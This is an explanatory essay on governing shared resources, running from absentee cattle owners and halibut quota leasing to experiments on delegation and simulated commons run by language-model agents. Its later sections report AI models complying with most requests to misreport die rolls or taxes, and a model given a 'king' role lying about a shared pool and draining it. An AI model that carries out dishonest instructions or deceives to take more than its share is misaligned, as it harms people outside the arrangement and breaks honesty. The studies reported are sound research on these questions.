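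*Capital on the move* (Turner 2008) describes a further stage of the same change in the Maasina region of Mali, part of the Niger floodplain. Turner surveyed herd ownership there in 1989 and 2003, and interviewed emigrants in the capital about their investments. Most Fulani families in Maasina now own only a very small part of the herds they look after. The other animals belong to rice farmers, merchants, Islamic priests and government officials.

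### How the pasture drops out of the bargain

An owner who lives in town knows how many calves were born and what the bulls sold for, but he doesn't see what condition the grass is in. This happens even on land that nobody shares. Western Confluence's *A way of life suffers under absentee landowners* quotes a resident sheep rancher who says that owners who live elsewhere don't know what happens on their ranches from day to day. Those owners bear the damage to their land themselves, while an absent owner who uses a common pasture shares the damage with every other user.

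The herder sees the grass every day, but the owner doesn't pay him to look after it. Turner describes three kinds of contract. Some herders charge by the head for a season, so they earn more by taking more animals. Others get the same monthly salary whether they walk the herd to distant grass or stay close to the village. In the third kind, a herding family looks after the owner's animals in return for milk, a yearly gift or some of the calves. Pay is often at or below what a herder needs to live on, and any extra work he does to care for the pasture is unpaid.

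An owner who keeps his cattle close to home can check on them, but they eat worse. If he sends them away, they eat better, but he can't watch the herder and may lose some to theft or neglect. Turner writes that brands help little because thieves can sell branded animals anyway. Fernandez-Gimenez cites research from 1992 in which owners in Mauritania and elsewhere kept their cattle near town, and the herds overgrazed the land around it. So owners can harm a pasture by supervising their herders more closely.

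The neighbours can scold the herder or refuse to let him camp, but the owner isn't there to hear about it. If they drive the herder away, the owner can hire another. This step has less evidence than the others. A research project on Mongolia set out to test the hypothesis that absent owners are harder for local institutions to sanction than other users, according to its summary on the grants site Grantome.

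### Absent owners who did little harm

Mongolia broke up its herding collectives in 1992, and many townspeople acquired animals they couldn't look after themselves. Fernandez-Gimenez spent 17 months in two rural districts in 1994 and 1995 and surveyed 102 herding households, chosen at random within wealth groups. She found that 44 per cent of them kept animals for absent owners. Given the African studies, she expected this to cause harm, or at least thought it worth checking for, but she found no detectable harm.

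In one district, Jinst, households with absentee-owned animals moved camp 3.8 times a year, compared with 2.9 for other households, and were more likely to keep some pasture in reserve for winter and spring. In the other, Bayan-Ovoo, households with absentee-owned animals had less access to winter shelters, which suggests weaker rights to winter grazing. Her comparison covers movements, rights and the make-up of herds, but not the condition of the grass.

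Nearly nine in ten absent owners were relatives, friends or acquaintances of the herder. They helped with transport and labour when he moved camp, and some boarded his children in town during the school year, so he had less reason to stay near the settlement. Herders also nearly always grazed their own animals in the same herd, so a herder who neglected the pasture would have left his own animals hungry as well as the owners'.

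Altanbulag, a district on the edge of the capital, had none of this protection. Many owners there were private investors or institutions in the city, and often both the owner and the herder were outsiders. The local government charged a permit fee for absentee-owned herds and kept the money. Residents complained about conflicts over pasture and campsites, but the government had not expelled the outsiders. Fernandez-Gimenez, who takes the case from a 1997 consultants' report, considers it an exception caused by the nearby city.

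The fee gave officials a reason to admit more herds, since they collected the money while the residents lost the grass. In the Niger floodplain, the resident Fulani clans charge outside herds for grazing themselves and keep priority on their own pastures. If they let in too many cattle, their own herds go short of grass. The village of Törbel avoided this problem by refusing grazing rights to outsiders who bought land there.

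Newer work in the Far North Region of Cameroon also finds little harm. In *The social context of herding contracts in the Far North Region*, an ethnographic study, Moritz, Ritchey and Kari (2011) report that contracts varied widely and had no negative effect on herds or rangeland management. They think the social organisation of the contracts may be the reason. Ohio State University's *Herding contracts and pastoral mobility* (2015) summarises a later study that followed herds over time. That study found no major differences between the movements of contract herds and independent ones, and absentee owners were as committed to open access as independent herders. But an owner gives up nothing by respecting a custom that lets everyone graze, so the study can't show whether absentee owners would have accepted a limit on their cattle.

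### Halibut quota and its holders ashore

Since 1993, British Columbia has managed its halibut fishery through individual transferable quotas. Each holder has a share of the permitted catch and can fish, sell or lease it. *The elephant in the room* (Pinkerton and Edwards 2009) examined how much quota was leased and compared the value of the catch with the lease price and the expense of fishing. Pinkerton and Edwards found that quota owners kept 70 per cent of the catch's value, which left 30 per cent for the boat, the skipper and the crew.

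Suppose a leased catch sells for $100,000, the trip costs $20,000 and the boat's fixed costs are $15,000. (The trip and boat costs are invented.) A fisher who owns no quota has $30,000 left after paying $70,000 for the lease, which is $5,000 less than he needs to cover the trip and the boat. A fisher who owns quota has already covered the boat's fixed costs by selling his own fish, so he makes $10,000 on the same lease. He can therefore outbid the fisher without quota, which pushes the lease price up further.

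*Canada : ITQs*, an article from ICSF, an organisation that supports small-scale fishers, gives the actual costs of one small-boat trip in March 2011. Lease fees took 75 per cent of the catch's value for halibut and sablefish, 50 per cent for rockfish and 38 per cent for lingcod. One trip is weak evidence, but the halibut figure is close to Pinkerton and Edwards's. Almost anyone may own Pacific quota, and ICSF contrasts this with Atlantic Canada, where owner-operator rules apply.

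Turris (2010), in *A rejoinder to E. Pinkerton et al., the elephant in the room*, disputed many of these claims, especially the claim that "armchair fishermen" were leasing out 79 per cent of the permitted halibut catch. He also argued that quotas, combined with catch monitoring and other tools, bring fishers' interests closer to the aims of management. Pinkerton and Edwards (2010), in *Ignoring market failure in quota leasing?*, replied that he had played down a problem made worse by unregulated, unrecorded leases. If leases go unrecorded, neither side can be very sure what percentage of the catch is leased out. Edwards and Pinkerton (2019), in *The hidden role of processors in an individual transferable quota fishery*, later added that fish processors were gaining increasing control of the fishery.

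This argument is mostly about who gets the money from the halibut. A tonne of quota allows a tonne of fish whether its holder is at sea or at home, so absentee ownership needn't increase the catch if observers can check the boats. Cattle owners in Baringo had no such cap. The halibut cap doesn't help the crew, who do the fishing and may earn very little from it.

### Delegates who answer to everyone

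A hired agent can also protect a commons. Valencia's canal guards worked for wages, but the farmers elected the officer who hired them. A guard in that position gains nothing by ignoring water theft, whereas a herder working for one investor may gain a lot by letting the cattle stray onto a neighbour's reserve.

Experiments have tested what happens when one user decides for all. In *Solving conflict over common pool resources through delegation to a stakeholder*, Bayle, Farolfi and colleagues (2024) had groups of three share a resource and vote on how much to take. If the vote failed, the experimenters picked one member at random to set a single amount for everyone. Overuse fell sharply, and most delegates chose the amount that was best for the group. In an earlier version, *The approval mechanism with delegation*, the delegate had to stay between the lowest and highest proposals, and the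 method worked especially well when approval had to be unanimous.

The appropriation game shows why a selfish delegate might choose well. Eight users who each decide alone end up with a joint surplus of 128. If one of them instead sets a single level, *x*, for all eight, total effort is 8*x* and his own surplus is *x*(18 − 2*x*), which is largest at *x* = 4.5. Total effort is then 36 and the group's surplus is 324, the maximum. His selfish choice is also best for the other seven because he can't take more without making them take more too.

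İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, divided twelve people into four teams, and each team elected a delegate. Together, the delegates had to contribute enough to prevent a loss. When their two teammates could each recommend an amount, delegates contributed significantly less than people who represented themselves, because they leaned towards the lower recommendation. Like these delegates, an AI agent working for one user has a client to satisfy and no authority to limit anyone else.

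### An AI agent beside a hired herder

| Question | Hired herder | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can others identify? | The herder by sight, and the owner if they ask around | Often just an account or a network address |
| Who bears a sanction? | The herder first; the owner if the herd has to leave | The account; the user only if a new one is hard to get |
| What does the agent observe? | Grass, water and other herds | Whatever pages, messages and errors its task brings up |
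| Can others shame or exclude it? | Both, and he may need the same pasture next year | Shame costs it nothing, and exclusion may last a day |
| How many can one owner send? | As many as he can pay and find | Hundreds, for little extra money |

The Mongolian herders looked after absent owners' animals well partly because they had sheep of their own in the herd. An AI agent has no such stake, and loses no income or friends if a forum closes or a maintainer gives up. Its developer can train it to respect a site's rules, and its user can tell it to, but people outside the arrangement lack the leverage that farmers have over a herder who must pass their fields again. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory study of a separate question, whether people give their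 agents cooperative instructions.

The problem gets worse when one user runs many agents. If a website allows each agent 100 requests an hour, a user with 300 agents can make 30,000. Hiring 300 herders is harder, because a cattle owner has to find them, pay them and worry that they might steal his calves.

An AI agent could be easier to govern than a herder in one respect, because software can log every request it makes. An owner in Bamako has only the herder's word for where the cattle grazed. A developer could show each user at the end of a job that the agent had fetched, for example, 4,000 pages from 60 small websites, though the user might not care.

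### Rules that reach the owner

Commons practice suggests that a penalty should apply to the person who set an agent's goal. At curl, banned senders opened new accounts, but a ban on the person would have lasted. Responsibility also needs to be divided between the user, who decides what to ask for and how many agents to run, and the developer, who chooses default settings that the user may never have seen. Old contracts show that people can enforce such arrangements. Fernandez-Gimenez quotes a Russian traveller of 1892 who found Mongolian herders keeping camels for a Chinese firm, with the whole community liable for any that went missing. A commons needs a similar guarantee, but one that makes the owner liable to the community instead of protecting the owner's property.

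Holding owners liable requires knowing who they are, so there must be some form of registration. Limits should then apply to each owner, across all of that owner's agents. Törbel's limit on cows applied to the family that owned them, regardless of how many herdsmen took them up the mountain. If a resource has a measurable capacity, as a server does, a cap on total use also helps protect it, even if some owners evade their individual limits.

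Software projects' 2026 rules match these principles only in part. The Linux kernel's label shows that AI helped with a change but doesn't identify who is responsible for it. LLVM comes closer by requiring a human to approve what an agent does. Ghostty's vouching rule recreates something like the personal tie between a Mongolian herder and his cousin in town. GitHub limits outsiders' open pull requests by account rather than by owner.

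If limits were set per owner, someone who never uses an agent could be tempted to rent out their allowance, as halibut quota holders in British Columbia lease out their quota. Making the registered owner liable for whatever the renter does would discourage this.

Registration could also reduce privacy. Many people who report security flaws to curl use pseudonyms, and some may have good reasons. An independent registry could keep names private and give each website a code that stays the same for all of one person's agents. The website could then count or ban a person's agents without knowing who the person was. But somebody has to pay for the registry, and if it charges a fee for every agent, it will have the same incentive to admit more agents that Altanbulag's officials had to admit more herds.

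## Laboratory experiments on communication, sanctions and delegation

Törbel's villagers could talk, count one another's cows and fine cheats, so a study of the village can't show which of these kept the pasture in good condition. In a laboratory, researchers can test each separately. They pay volunteers based on their performance in a game, let some groups talk or fine one another, and compare the results.

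### Talk and fines in the appropriation game

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom and colleagues had groups of eight play repeated rounds of the appropriation game. Players who could talk met face to face, either once or before every round, and then made their decisions in private. Nobody could enforce what they had agreed. In some groups, players could also pay a fee to fine one another. The researchers imposed this system on some groups and let others vote on it. The results below are for players who had 25 units of effort per round.

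| What players could do | Share of the largest possible surplus | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and fine, under imposed rules | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once and fine, after voting for fines | 93% | 90% |

The model predicts that eight selfish players will keep 39.5 per cent of the possible surplus, and the silent groups kept less. Fines without talk raised the surplus, but players spent most of it on fining one another. A single conversation raised the surplus more and cost nothing. The most successful groups agreed on a limit, voted for fines to enforce it and then rarely had to use them.

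The groups that voted against fines kept 56 per cent, about the same as groups that talked once and had no vote. They should have done unusually badly if groups that vote for fines are more willing to cooperate to begin with. This is only weak evidence against that possibility, because there were so few groups.

Communication helped less when players had more effort to spend. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) reports that, with repeated communication, players with little effort to spend achieved nearly 100 per cent of the maximum surplus, while those with a lot achieved about 60 per cent, somewhat below the figure in the table.

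The game's payoffs may explain this. If eight players put in 4.5 units each, the best amount for the group, each earns 40.5. A player who breaks this agreement to earn as much as he can will put in all his units if he has only 10, and the others' earnings fall by 15 per cent. If he has 25, he puts in about 20, and their earnings fall by 44 per cent. AI delegation increases the effort each user can put in, so one user who breaks an agreement can do more damage.

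### Why promises work without enforcement

Ostrom stressed in her Nobel lecture that "cheap talk", meaning promises nobody can enforce, reduces overharvesting and raises joint earnings. In standard game theory, such promises shouldn't change anything, because people still gain by breaking them.

Researchers have several explanations for why communication increases cooperation, which may all be partly right. Talking helps players understand the game and work out the best outcome for everyone. It also lets them judge who is likely to cooperate, make commitments to one another and form norms, and it can turn eight strangers into something like a group. It also reassures players who will take less from the shared resource only if others do.

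Promises reassure players less if they can't see whether others are keeping them. When experiments limited what players knew about one another's harvests, groups that could talk found it harder to work out effective rules, and groups that couldn't talk declined faster.

Outside enforcement isn't always an improvement. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) tested a quota with weak enforcement. The quota worked in the early rounds, but its effect wore off as players realised how little they lost by breaking it.

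### When people pay to punish

Fining a free-rider is itself a public good, because one person pays to impose the fine and everyone benefits. Selfish players would therefore leave it to others. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2009 award describes many people's willingness to pay anyway as a major finding of Ostrom's experiments.

Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic punishment in humans*, tested whether people would pay to punish free-riders, using groups of four whose members changed every round. Each player could put any of 20 units of money into a common project, which returned 0.4 units to every member for each unit put in. If all four contributed everything, each finished with 32 units. If one contributed nothing and the others contributed everything, the free-rider finished with 44 and the others with 24. Players could then pay one unit to take three from another player,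 so four units spent on punishment cancelled the 12 units gained by free-riding. Contributions rose when players could punish and fell when they couldn't. Punishers had little to gain, because they wouldn't meet the same free-rider again.

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from a similar game played in 16 cities. In some, including Muscat and Athens, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. This was rare in Boston, and more common where the rule of law was weak and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar offences. In the places where it was common, punishment did little to increase cooperation. Any online commons that lets anonymous users penalise one another risks the same problem, since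 people whose agents have been blocked may use the same tools to retaliate.

Punishment was also less effective when the resource grew back. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by Janssen, Ostrom and others in which players moved figures around a screen and collected tokens. New tokens appeared near uncollected ones, so a group that cleared an area too quickly lost its future harvest. Talk raised joint earnings, but fines without talk did not. A player can learn from a fine that somebody is angry, but not which tokens to leave or when to come back. The players first had to work out a plan, which required talking.

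### Artificial delegates and a shared target

None of these players could delegate their decisions to a machine. Researchers have studied such delegation mostly with the collective-risk dilemma, a game in which a group must raise a fixed sum or risk losing everything its members have kept.

Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used groups of six. Each person started with 40 units and could give 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raised at least 120, its members kept whatever they hadn't given. Otherwise they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. Someone who gives 20 in a successful group keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each person has a one in ten chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. So the group gains a lot by reaching the target, but each member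 would prefer the others to give the units needed.

Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple programs, labelled only with letters, to play all ten rounds for them. Three of the programs gave a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4), one gave only when the others had been generous, and one gave only when the others had fallen short. Still other participants adjusted a program's settings themselves. Nobody could change their program once the game started.

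Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose a program and seven of the eight that customised one. With so few groups, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five, even when the two kinds of delegation are combined. Earnings also varied more between participants when they delegated. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, though those who had customised their program were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one from the list.

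Terrucha and colleagues ran a larger online experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four, and got different results. Each person again had 40 units, and the group had to raise 80 of its 160 in ten rounds or face a 50 per cent risk of loss. Some people could give 0, 2 or 4 per round, and others any whole number from 0 to 4. Those who delegated did so by programming an agent to respond to what the others had given in the previous round. They could also set it to change strategy once the common fund reached a level they chose.

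In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 groups that delegated. With five possible contributions, 91 per cent of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with about half of those that delegated. With three, success rates did not differ significantly.

The delegators' agents gave something in more of the rounds, and when there were three possible contributions, their groups gave more in total. But the totals varied widely around the target, and a group gains nothing by coming close. If each member gives 19, the fund is four short and each has an even chance of keeping the remaining 21, worth 10.5 on average. Giving nothing would have been worth 20 on average, and giving one more unit each would have guaranteed 20.

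If three agents give 2 in every round and the fourth gives 1, the fund ends at 70 and the group misses its target. People playing for themselves would notice the gap in the last few rounds and could fill it. Most of the agents could also respond to the others, but in practice they gave nearly the same amount throughout. As a result, some people paid much more than others in the same group, and inequality was higher with delegation.

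### Commitment before the game

Delegation can help because it makes people decide before they have seen anyone else's behaviour. Someone playing for herself may plan to give 2 in every round, then see another player give nothing and stop giving out of anger or fear of being exploited. If she has already programmed an agent to give 2, it will keep giving 2. Fernández Domingos and colleagues call delegation a commitment device because it removes both the temptation to change course and the chance to retaliate.

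Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe earlier work by de Melo and others, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly. People also behaved more fairly when they were asked to write down in advance what they would do in each situation. The benefit may therefore come mainly from deciding early and being unable to change one's mind, rather than from using a machine.

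After the first game, Terrucha and colleagues ran a second one that participants had not expected and let delegators reprogram their agents. Delegators whose groups had failed raised their contributions sharply. Among groups that had played for themselves, those that had failed tended to give much less than those that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators may see a low contribution as a programming mistake, whereas other players see it as a betrayal. They conclude that delegation seems fundamental to keeping up cooperation in the long term. Two games are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since only seven of the groups that played for themselves had failed the first one. Delegators were also still less successful in the second game when there were five possible contributions.

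Differences in design may explain why delegation looked better in 2022. The earlier groups were larger, which makes it harder for people to coordinate without delegates, and they faced a 90 per cent risk. At 50 per cent, a group does equally well on average whether everyone contributes a fair share or nobody contributes, so agreeing on the target is harder. Being able to give 1 also let people be a little selfish without giving nothing, which may have provoked the others less. In Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, a model without human players, delegation did better when mistakes were fairly rare, so the model's results differ from the later experiment's on how much delegates' errors matter.

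Unlike these programs, an AI agent built on a language model could watch the fund and make up a shortfall in the last round, which would keep the delegates from missing the target. But its user can also change its instructions halfway through, so delegating to it would not bind the user to a plan. A job seeker who has told her agent to send five applications a week can raise that to two hundred as soon as she hears that others have done so.

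People may also behave worse when they know that some of the other players are machines. In 16 other groups in the 2022 experiment, three people played alongside three agents copied from successful groups. Eleven of these groups reached the target, hardly more than the groups with only human players. In the groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had given more, though the agents had given very slightly more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. A community that blames its agents for a shortfall could overlook the people who instructed them.

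### Dishonesty through a machine

Participants in the collective-risk dilemma had to choose exactly what their agent would do or pick from a short list. People usually give an AI system a goal and leave the details to it. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference affects honesty.

Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others had a machine report for them. When they told it which number to report for each roll, about 75 per cent asked for honest reports. When they trained it by picking one of three sets of example reports, about half chose the honest set. When they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent chose full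 accuracy. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had almost the same results.

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she only asked for a good result, whereas someone who types "report a six whenever I roll a one" has plainly asked for a lie. For a commons, the worrying instruction may be one that sounds innocent, such as "get me as many interviews as you can", because it lets the user avoid asking how the AI gets them.

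Participants then wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating, the same as with explicit rules, and they didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than human agents. But the machines complied far more often. Across this experiment and a later one on tax, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, even though they earned more by complying. In the die-roll game, Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

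Nobody in the die-roll game lost money to another participant, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax. People earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. The machines complied with about 60 per cent of the requests to declare nothing, a lower rate than in the die-roll game. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked human agents to, telling machines to declare 83 per cent of the income on average and human agents 85 per cent.

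Warnings helped, but a general reminder about fairness did less than an outright ban on misreporting in the specific task. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. Köbis and colleagues point out that this is hard to do at scale because each task needs its own ban. A maintainer could publish such a ban for one project, but cannot attach it to the instructions that strangers give their agents.

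These results are consistent with those from the collective-risk dilemma, where a person who programmed an agent to give nothing risked making the group fail and losing her own money. In the die-roll game, lying simply earned people more money, and in the tax game the charity bore the loss. Overusing a commons is closer to the tax game, because most of the damage falls on others. Human agents who refuse a dishonest order also protect people outside the arrangement, and a user who switches to a more obedient machine removes that protection.

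### Language models in negotiations

Language models can also bargain, advise and mediate. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. Players took turns proposing a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the others could accept or decline.

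Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested offers, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate took the player's turn. Players liked the adviser best, with 44 per cent preferring it and only 19 per cent choosing the delegate. But groups' joint earnings rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. The model's offers created more value than human ones throughout, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them.

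The delegates also helped the people they traded with. Players who didn't use the AI earned 21.6 per cent more because better offers were available to them. Zhu and colleagues caution that this is one stylised game. It also differs from a commons because a trade needs the other side's consent. A recruiter cannot decline an application before it enters the queue, nor can a maintainer decline a bug report, and the other people waiting have no say. An agent that is good at finding mutually useful trades may therefore still overload a shared resource.

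AI mediation looks more promising for the kind of talk that helped Ostrom's groups. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which people found a group consensus written with AI clearer and less biased, and in which AI moderation made negotiations seem fairer and more efficient. But these studies measured how people felt about the process, and people who are pleased with an agreement may still break it.

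It's less clear how well non-binding talk would work if an AI wrote the promises. If talk works because it helps people understand the game, a language model could explain the best joint strategy faster than eight players could work it out. If it works because people commit themselves and judge one another's sincerity, a promise that took no thought should count for less. An experiment could test these explanations separately by having an AI explain the game to some groups and write the players' promises in others.

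### Small stakes, few rounds and closed groups

All these experiments used small sums. Reporting ten die rolls honestly earned 35 cents on average and reporting ten sixes earned 60, so a liar stood to gain about 25 cents. Köbis and colleagues note that cheating in this game predicts some behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport. But someone who has been out of work for months has far more to gain from a dishonest job application.

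The games were also short. Ten rounds may be enough to show whether people keep a promise for half an hour, but not whether it lasts across generations. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno observe that research on people's use of AI has not yet followed whole populations over long periods. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) still list as an open question whether delegation to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest, and propose experiments with repeated interaction.

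Membership may be the most serious difference between these experiments and the open web. Players knew the size of their group, and nobody could join partway through. In the collective-risk dilemma, they also knew the exact target and the group's running total, and each had one agent. On the open web, strangers arrive all the time, nobody knows how much neglect a forum can take before its contributors leave, and one user can run hundreds of agents. A closer test would let players buy extra agents for a few cents each, admit newcomers partway through, and report the state of the resource several rounds late.

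## Simulated commons run by AI agents

The delegation experiments needed people to instruct the agents, which kept the groups small and the games short. In simulations, language models play every role, so a researcher can run the same commons many times, change one rule and see what happens to the resource.

### The GovSim fishery

Much of this work builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and co-authors published in 2024. Five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which adapts the game, a run lasts at most 12 months, the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons, and between catches the agents learn what everyone took and can negotiate.

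A full lake can yield 50 tons a month, because the 50 tons left behind grow back to 100. Each of the five agents can therefore take 10 tons a month, or 120 over the year. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake refills only to 80, then to 40, and the agents empty it in the third month, ending up with 32 tons each.

In GovSim's 2024 fishing simulation, most models emptied the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) summarizes the reason as a failure to think through the long-term effects of a catch. Newer results are better, at least in easier games. When Borah gave four agents equal power over a shared pool of money, five of the six models in the main results sustained the pool for all 12 rounds in every run. But this game also paid each agent a quarter of what was left in the pool, so taking $3 brought an agent only 25 cents more than leaving it. The temptation to take was much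 weaker than in GovSim.

Simple learning programs can also manage the GovSim lake. In *Kant-Q* (2026), programs trained to raise the group's total catch kept the fish population alive, but they divided the catch unequally and averaged 113 tons each. When they were trained to find one catch size for all five to take, each got 120 tons. The delegate who set one level of effort for all eight users in the appropriation game did well for the same reason.

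### Scarcity, numbers and unequal power

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a resource grows back more slowly. Four copies of one model each played an electricity consumer that generated some power by day and needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. If its own battery couldn't supply enough, an agent could request the rest from a shared reserve that regrew fastest when half full. The agents couldn't communicate. They were told to keep their own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve for everyone.

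Together the four agents needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. When it could regrow by at least that much each round, all three models tested sustained it. When it could regrow by at most 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. With a maximum regrowth of 9.17 kWh, the agents could have closed the gap by each cutting their night-time use by less than 5 per cent. They bore the consequences themselves, because at least 93 per cent of the electricity they had to take from the utility grid came in the second half of the run.

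Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish users who plan ahead would preserve it if each round counted for 95 per cent as much as the one before, but would drain it at 90 per cent, much as the models did. The experiment doesn't establish whether the models planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrew or failed to coordinate. More reasoning effort greatly reduced the damage for Gemini but didn't help GPT or Grok.

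Selfish strategies can also spread more widely when larger groups share a commons. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies as computer code, some for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever had done better. In the common-pool game, groups of four ended up with 91 per cent of the possible welfare, on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. Groups of 64 ended up with 15 per cent, and about four fifths of the users had adopted selfish strategies.

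Willis and colleagues think chance protects small groups. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and these groups will do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 will almost never form without a selfish member. In mixed groups, the selfish members usually do better than the rest, so others imitate them.

Borah tested unequal power, following an experiment Ostrom ran with human players. A "boss" moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken, but had the same limit. A "king" also moved last and could take everything that remained. Across eleven models, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds fell by 34.5 per cent on average with a boss and by 72.7 per cent with a king. It fell by 87.3 per cent when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

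With GPT-4o-mini as king, the pool collapsed in the first round of every run, so the king lost eleven more rounds of income. The same model answered every question correctly in a separate test of how much an agent could sustainably take, so being able to identify the sustainable amount was evidently not enough to keep the king from exceeding it. GPT-4o as king prevented collapse in every run when it could not lie, but in only 60 per cent of runs when it could.

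### Laws that agents write for themselves

Agents in these games could not change the rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) introduces a version of the fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, in which they can. Each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a month, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings leaves the game for good. After each catch the agents talk, and any of them may propose a law written as a short computer program. A checker tests the law on a copy of the game, and the agents see a summary of the law, along with its immediate effects, before they vote.

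A law that wins a majority runs automatically every month. It can cap catches, fine members, move savings through a common treasury or expel someone. Enforcement is free and never fails, whereas Valencia's farmers had to pay guards.

Rehm ran eight models five times each. When the lake could yield 50 tons a month and the agents needed only 35, the community survived intact in 52.5 per cent of runs without laws and 75.0 per cent with them. "Intact" means that the run lasted 12 months and nobody starved, so a community that had expelled a member could still count. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but not after correction for the six such comparisons Rehm made (p = .211).

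Laws made no significant difference when fish were scarce. In one version the lake's capacity shrank to 65 tons, which left no slack, and 5 per cent of communities survived intact whether or not they had laws. In the harshest version the capacity shrank to 56 tons, so the lake could yield 28 tons a month, enough for four agents but not five. None of the 40 communities without laws survived intact, and only one with laws did.

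The agents could think of laws that might have saved them. They rarely passed them.

| Kind of law | Share of all proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for poorer members | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion at some later time, with nobody named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

To find out why, Rehm took one law from a run and put it to repeated votes with small changes. The law won 8.3 per cent of votes when it expelled a named agent at once, and 54.7 per cent when it would expel someone in a later month. Two thirds of the voters' written reasons for their votes on the delayed version mentioned the expulsion, so they hadn't overlooked it. Törbel's limit on cows also applied to everyone in advance and named nobody, which may have made it easier to accept.

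The voting requirement was only part of the problem. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 expulsion laws that named specific agents would have removed at least two at once, though a full lake could have fed four. Voters may have had good reason to reject some of these laws. When Rehm let a single agent pass laws without a majority, intact survival rose only from 2.5 to 15.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. Agents with this power passed fewer laws than the voters had.

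Two other changes worked better. Letting the models reason for longer raised survival to 27.5 per cent, but every surviving community expelled at least one member. Starting the treasury with 100 tons' worth of savings also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, and ten of those eleven communities kept all five members. Rehm's agents had to choose within a few rounds, whereas late marriage and emigration could limit Törbel's population over centuries.

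### How large a group can hold its leader to account

Rehm's agents vote on every law, whereas those in *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) can hand their decisions to a leader, called a centre, and leave if it exploits them. An agent on its own loses *κ* each round. A group splits a single loss of *κ* equally, so each of its *m* members, including the centre, loses *κ*/*m*. The other members, called delegates, also lose *ℓ* per round because somebody else decides for them.

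Joining an honest centre is worthwhile if the saving, *κ* − *κ*/*m*, is at least as large as *ℓ*. Rearranged, this gives the smallest worthwhile group:

*m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*)

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *κ* at 1 and *ℓ* at 0.6. The result is 2.5, so a group needs at least three members.

The upper limit depends on how much the centre gains by cheating. The centre can take *d* per round from a delegate, who can't leave until the current epoch of *L* rounds ends. The game continues after each round with probability *δ*, so later rounds count for slightly less. Over one epoch, the centre can expect to take *d*(1 − *δ*ᴸ)/(1 − *δ*) from that delegate.

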